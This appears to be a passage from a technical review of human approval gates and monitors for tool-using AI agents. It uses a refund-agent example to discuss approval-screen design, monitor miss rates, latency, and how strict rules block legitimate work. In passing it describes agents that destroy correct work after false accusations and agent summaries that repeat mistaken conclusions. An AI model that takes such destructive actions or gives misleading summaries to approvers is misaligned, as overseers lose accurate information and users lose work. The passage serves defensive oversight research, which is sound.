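| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
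| Also the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain. It was 7.9 points after adjustment, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens each led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

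The best screen quoted the original restriction, showed the exact action, stated its combined effect and linked that statement to the evidence. Suppose the refund agent asks a supervisor, "Parcel missing, please approve $120." A screen built on the same principles would show:

- **Rule:** The shop refunds an order in full if the parcel has not arrived ten days after dispatch.
- **Action:** Pay $120 to the card used for order 5512.
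- **Combined effect:** With the earlier $40 credit, the customer would get back $160 on a $120 order.
- **Evidence:** Tracking showed "in transit" at midnight. Nobody has read the courier's live record today.

Software should build the approver's screen from recorded events, because an agent that has wrongly concluded that the parcel is missing will repeat the mistake in its summary. Software can also miss unsafe cases. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 and reported six as uncertain. An approver would get no warning about the seven it missed.

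The approval should cover only the order, amount and card on the screen, and the gate should require a new approval if any of them changes. In NOMOS, each attempt to write uses up the user's confirmation, so even a retry needs a new one. The shop doesn't need to be that strict after a timeout, because a retry with the same idempotency key is the same refund. It could attach the approval to the key.

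### Delay and blocked work

The rules take almost no time to run. NOMOS takes microseconds per decision, and the monitor in Hossain and colleagues' study added about 24 milliseconds per check. Waiting for a person takes longer. In Cordon's tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection, 31.4 seconds when every risky workflow was approved, and 23.6 seconds when every one was rejected, because the agent stopped sooner. The test fixed the approver's answers in advance, but a busy supervisor could take hours.

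Blocking legitimate work can be a much larger problem. On AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat, one repair to a NOMOS rule stopped attacks that had succeeded in 15 of 105 runs, but ordinary task completion fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule blocked actions on any destination the user had not named, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to look one up. Hossain and colleagues' gate blocked less legitimate work. For one agent, it cut runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while ordinary completions fell only from 104 to 100. When part of the event record was missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, completion fell to 76.7%.

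A check that applies only to destructive actions can prevent harm even when the agent still holds a mistaken belief. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of an error. One check blocked deletions and similar calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. It reduced this damage by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the accusation.

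An action that is reversible early in a task may become irreversible later. MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, while *POLAR* (2026) proposes judging reversibility from the current state just before the call. If the bank let the shop cancel refunds until the evening, a supervisor could review all of that day's refunds before the deadline. Any refund made after the deadline would have to be checked before it was issued.

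When the courier's system is down, the gate can't check whether the parcel has arrived. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, instead of silently refusing them. The supervisor could then phone the depot while the agent tells the customer why her refund is delayed.
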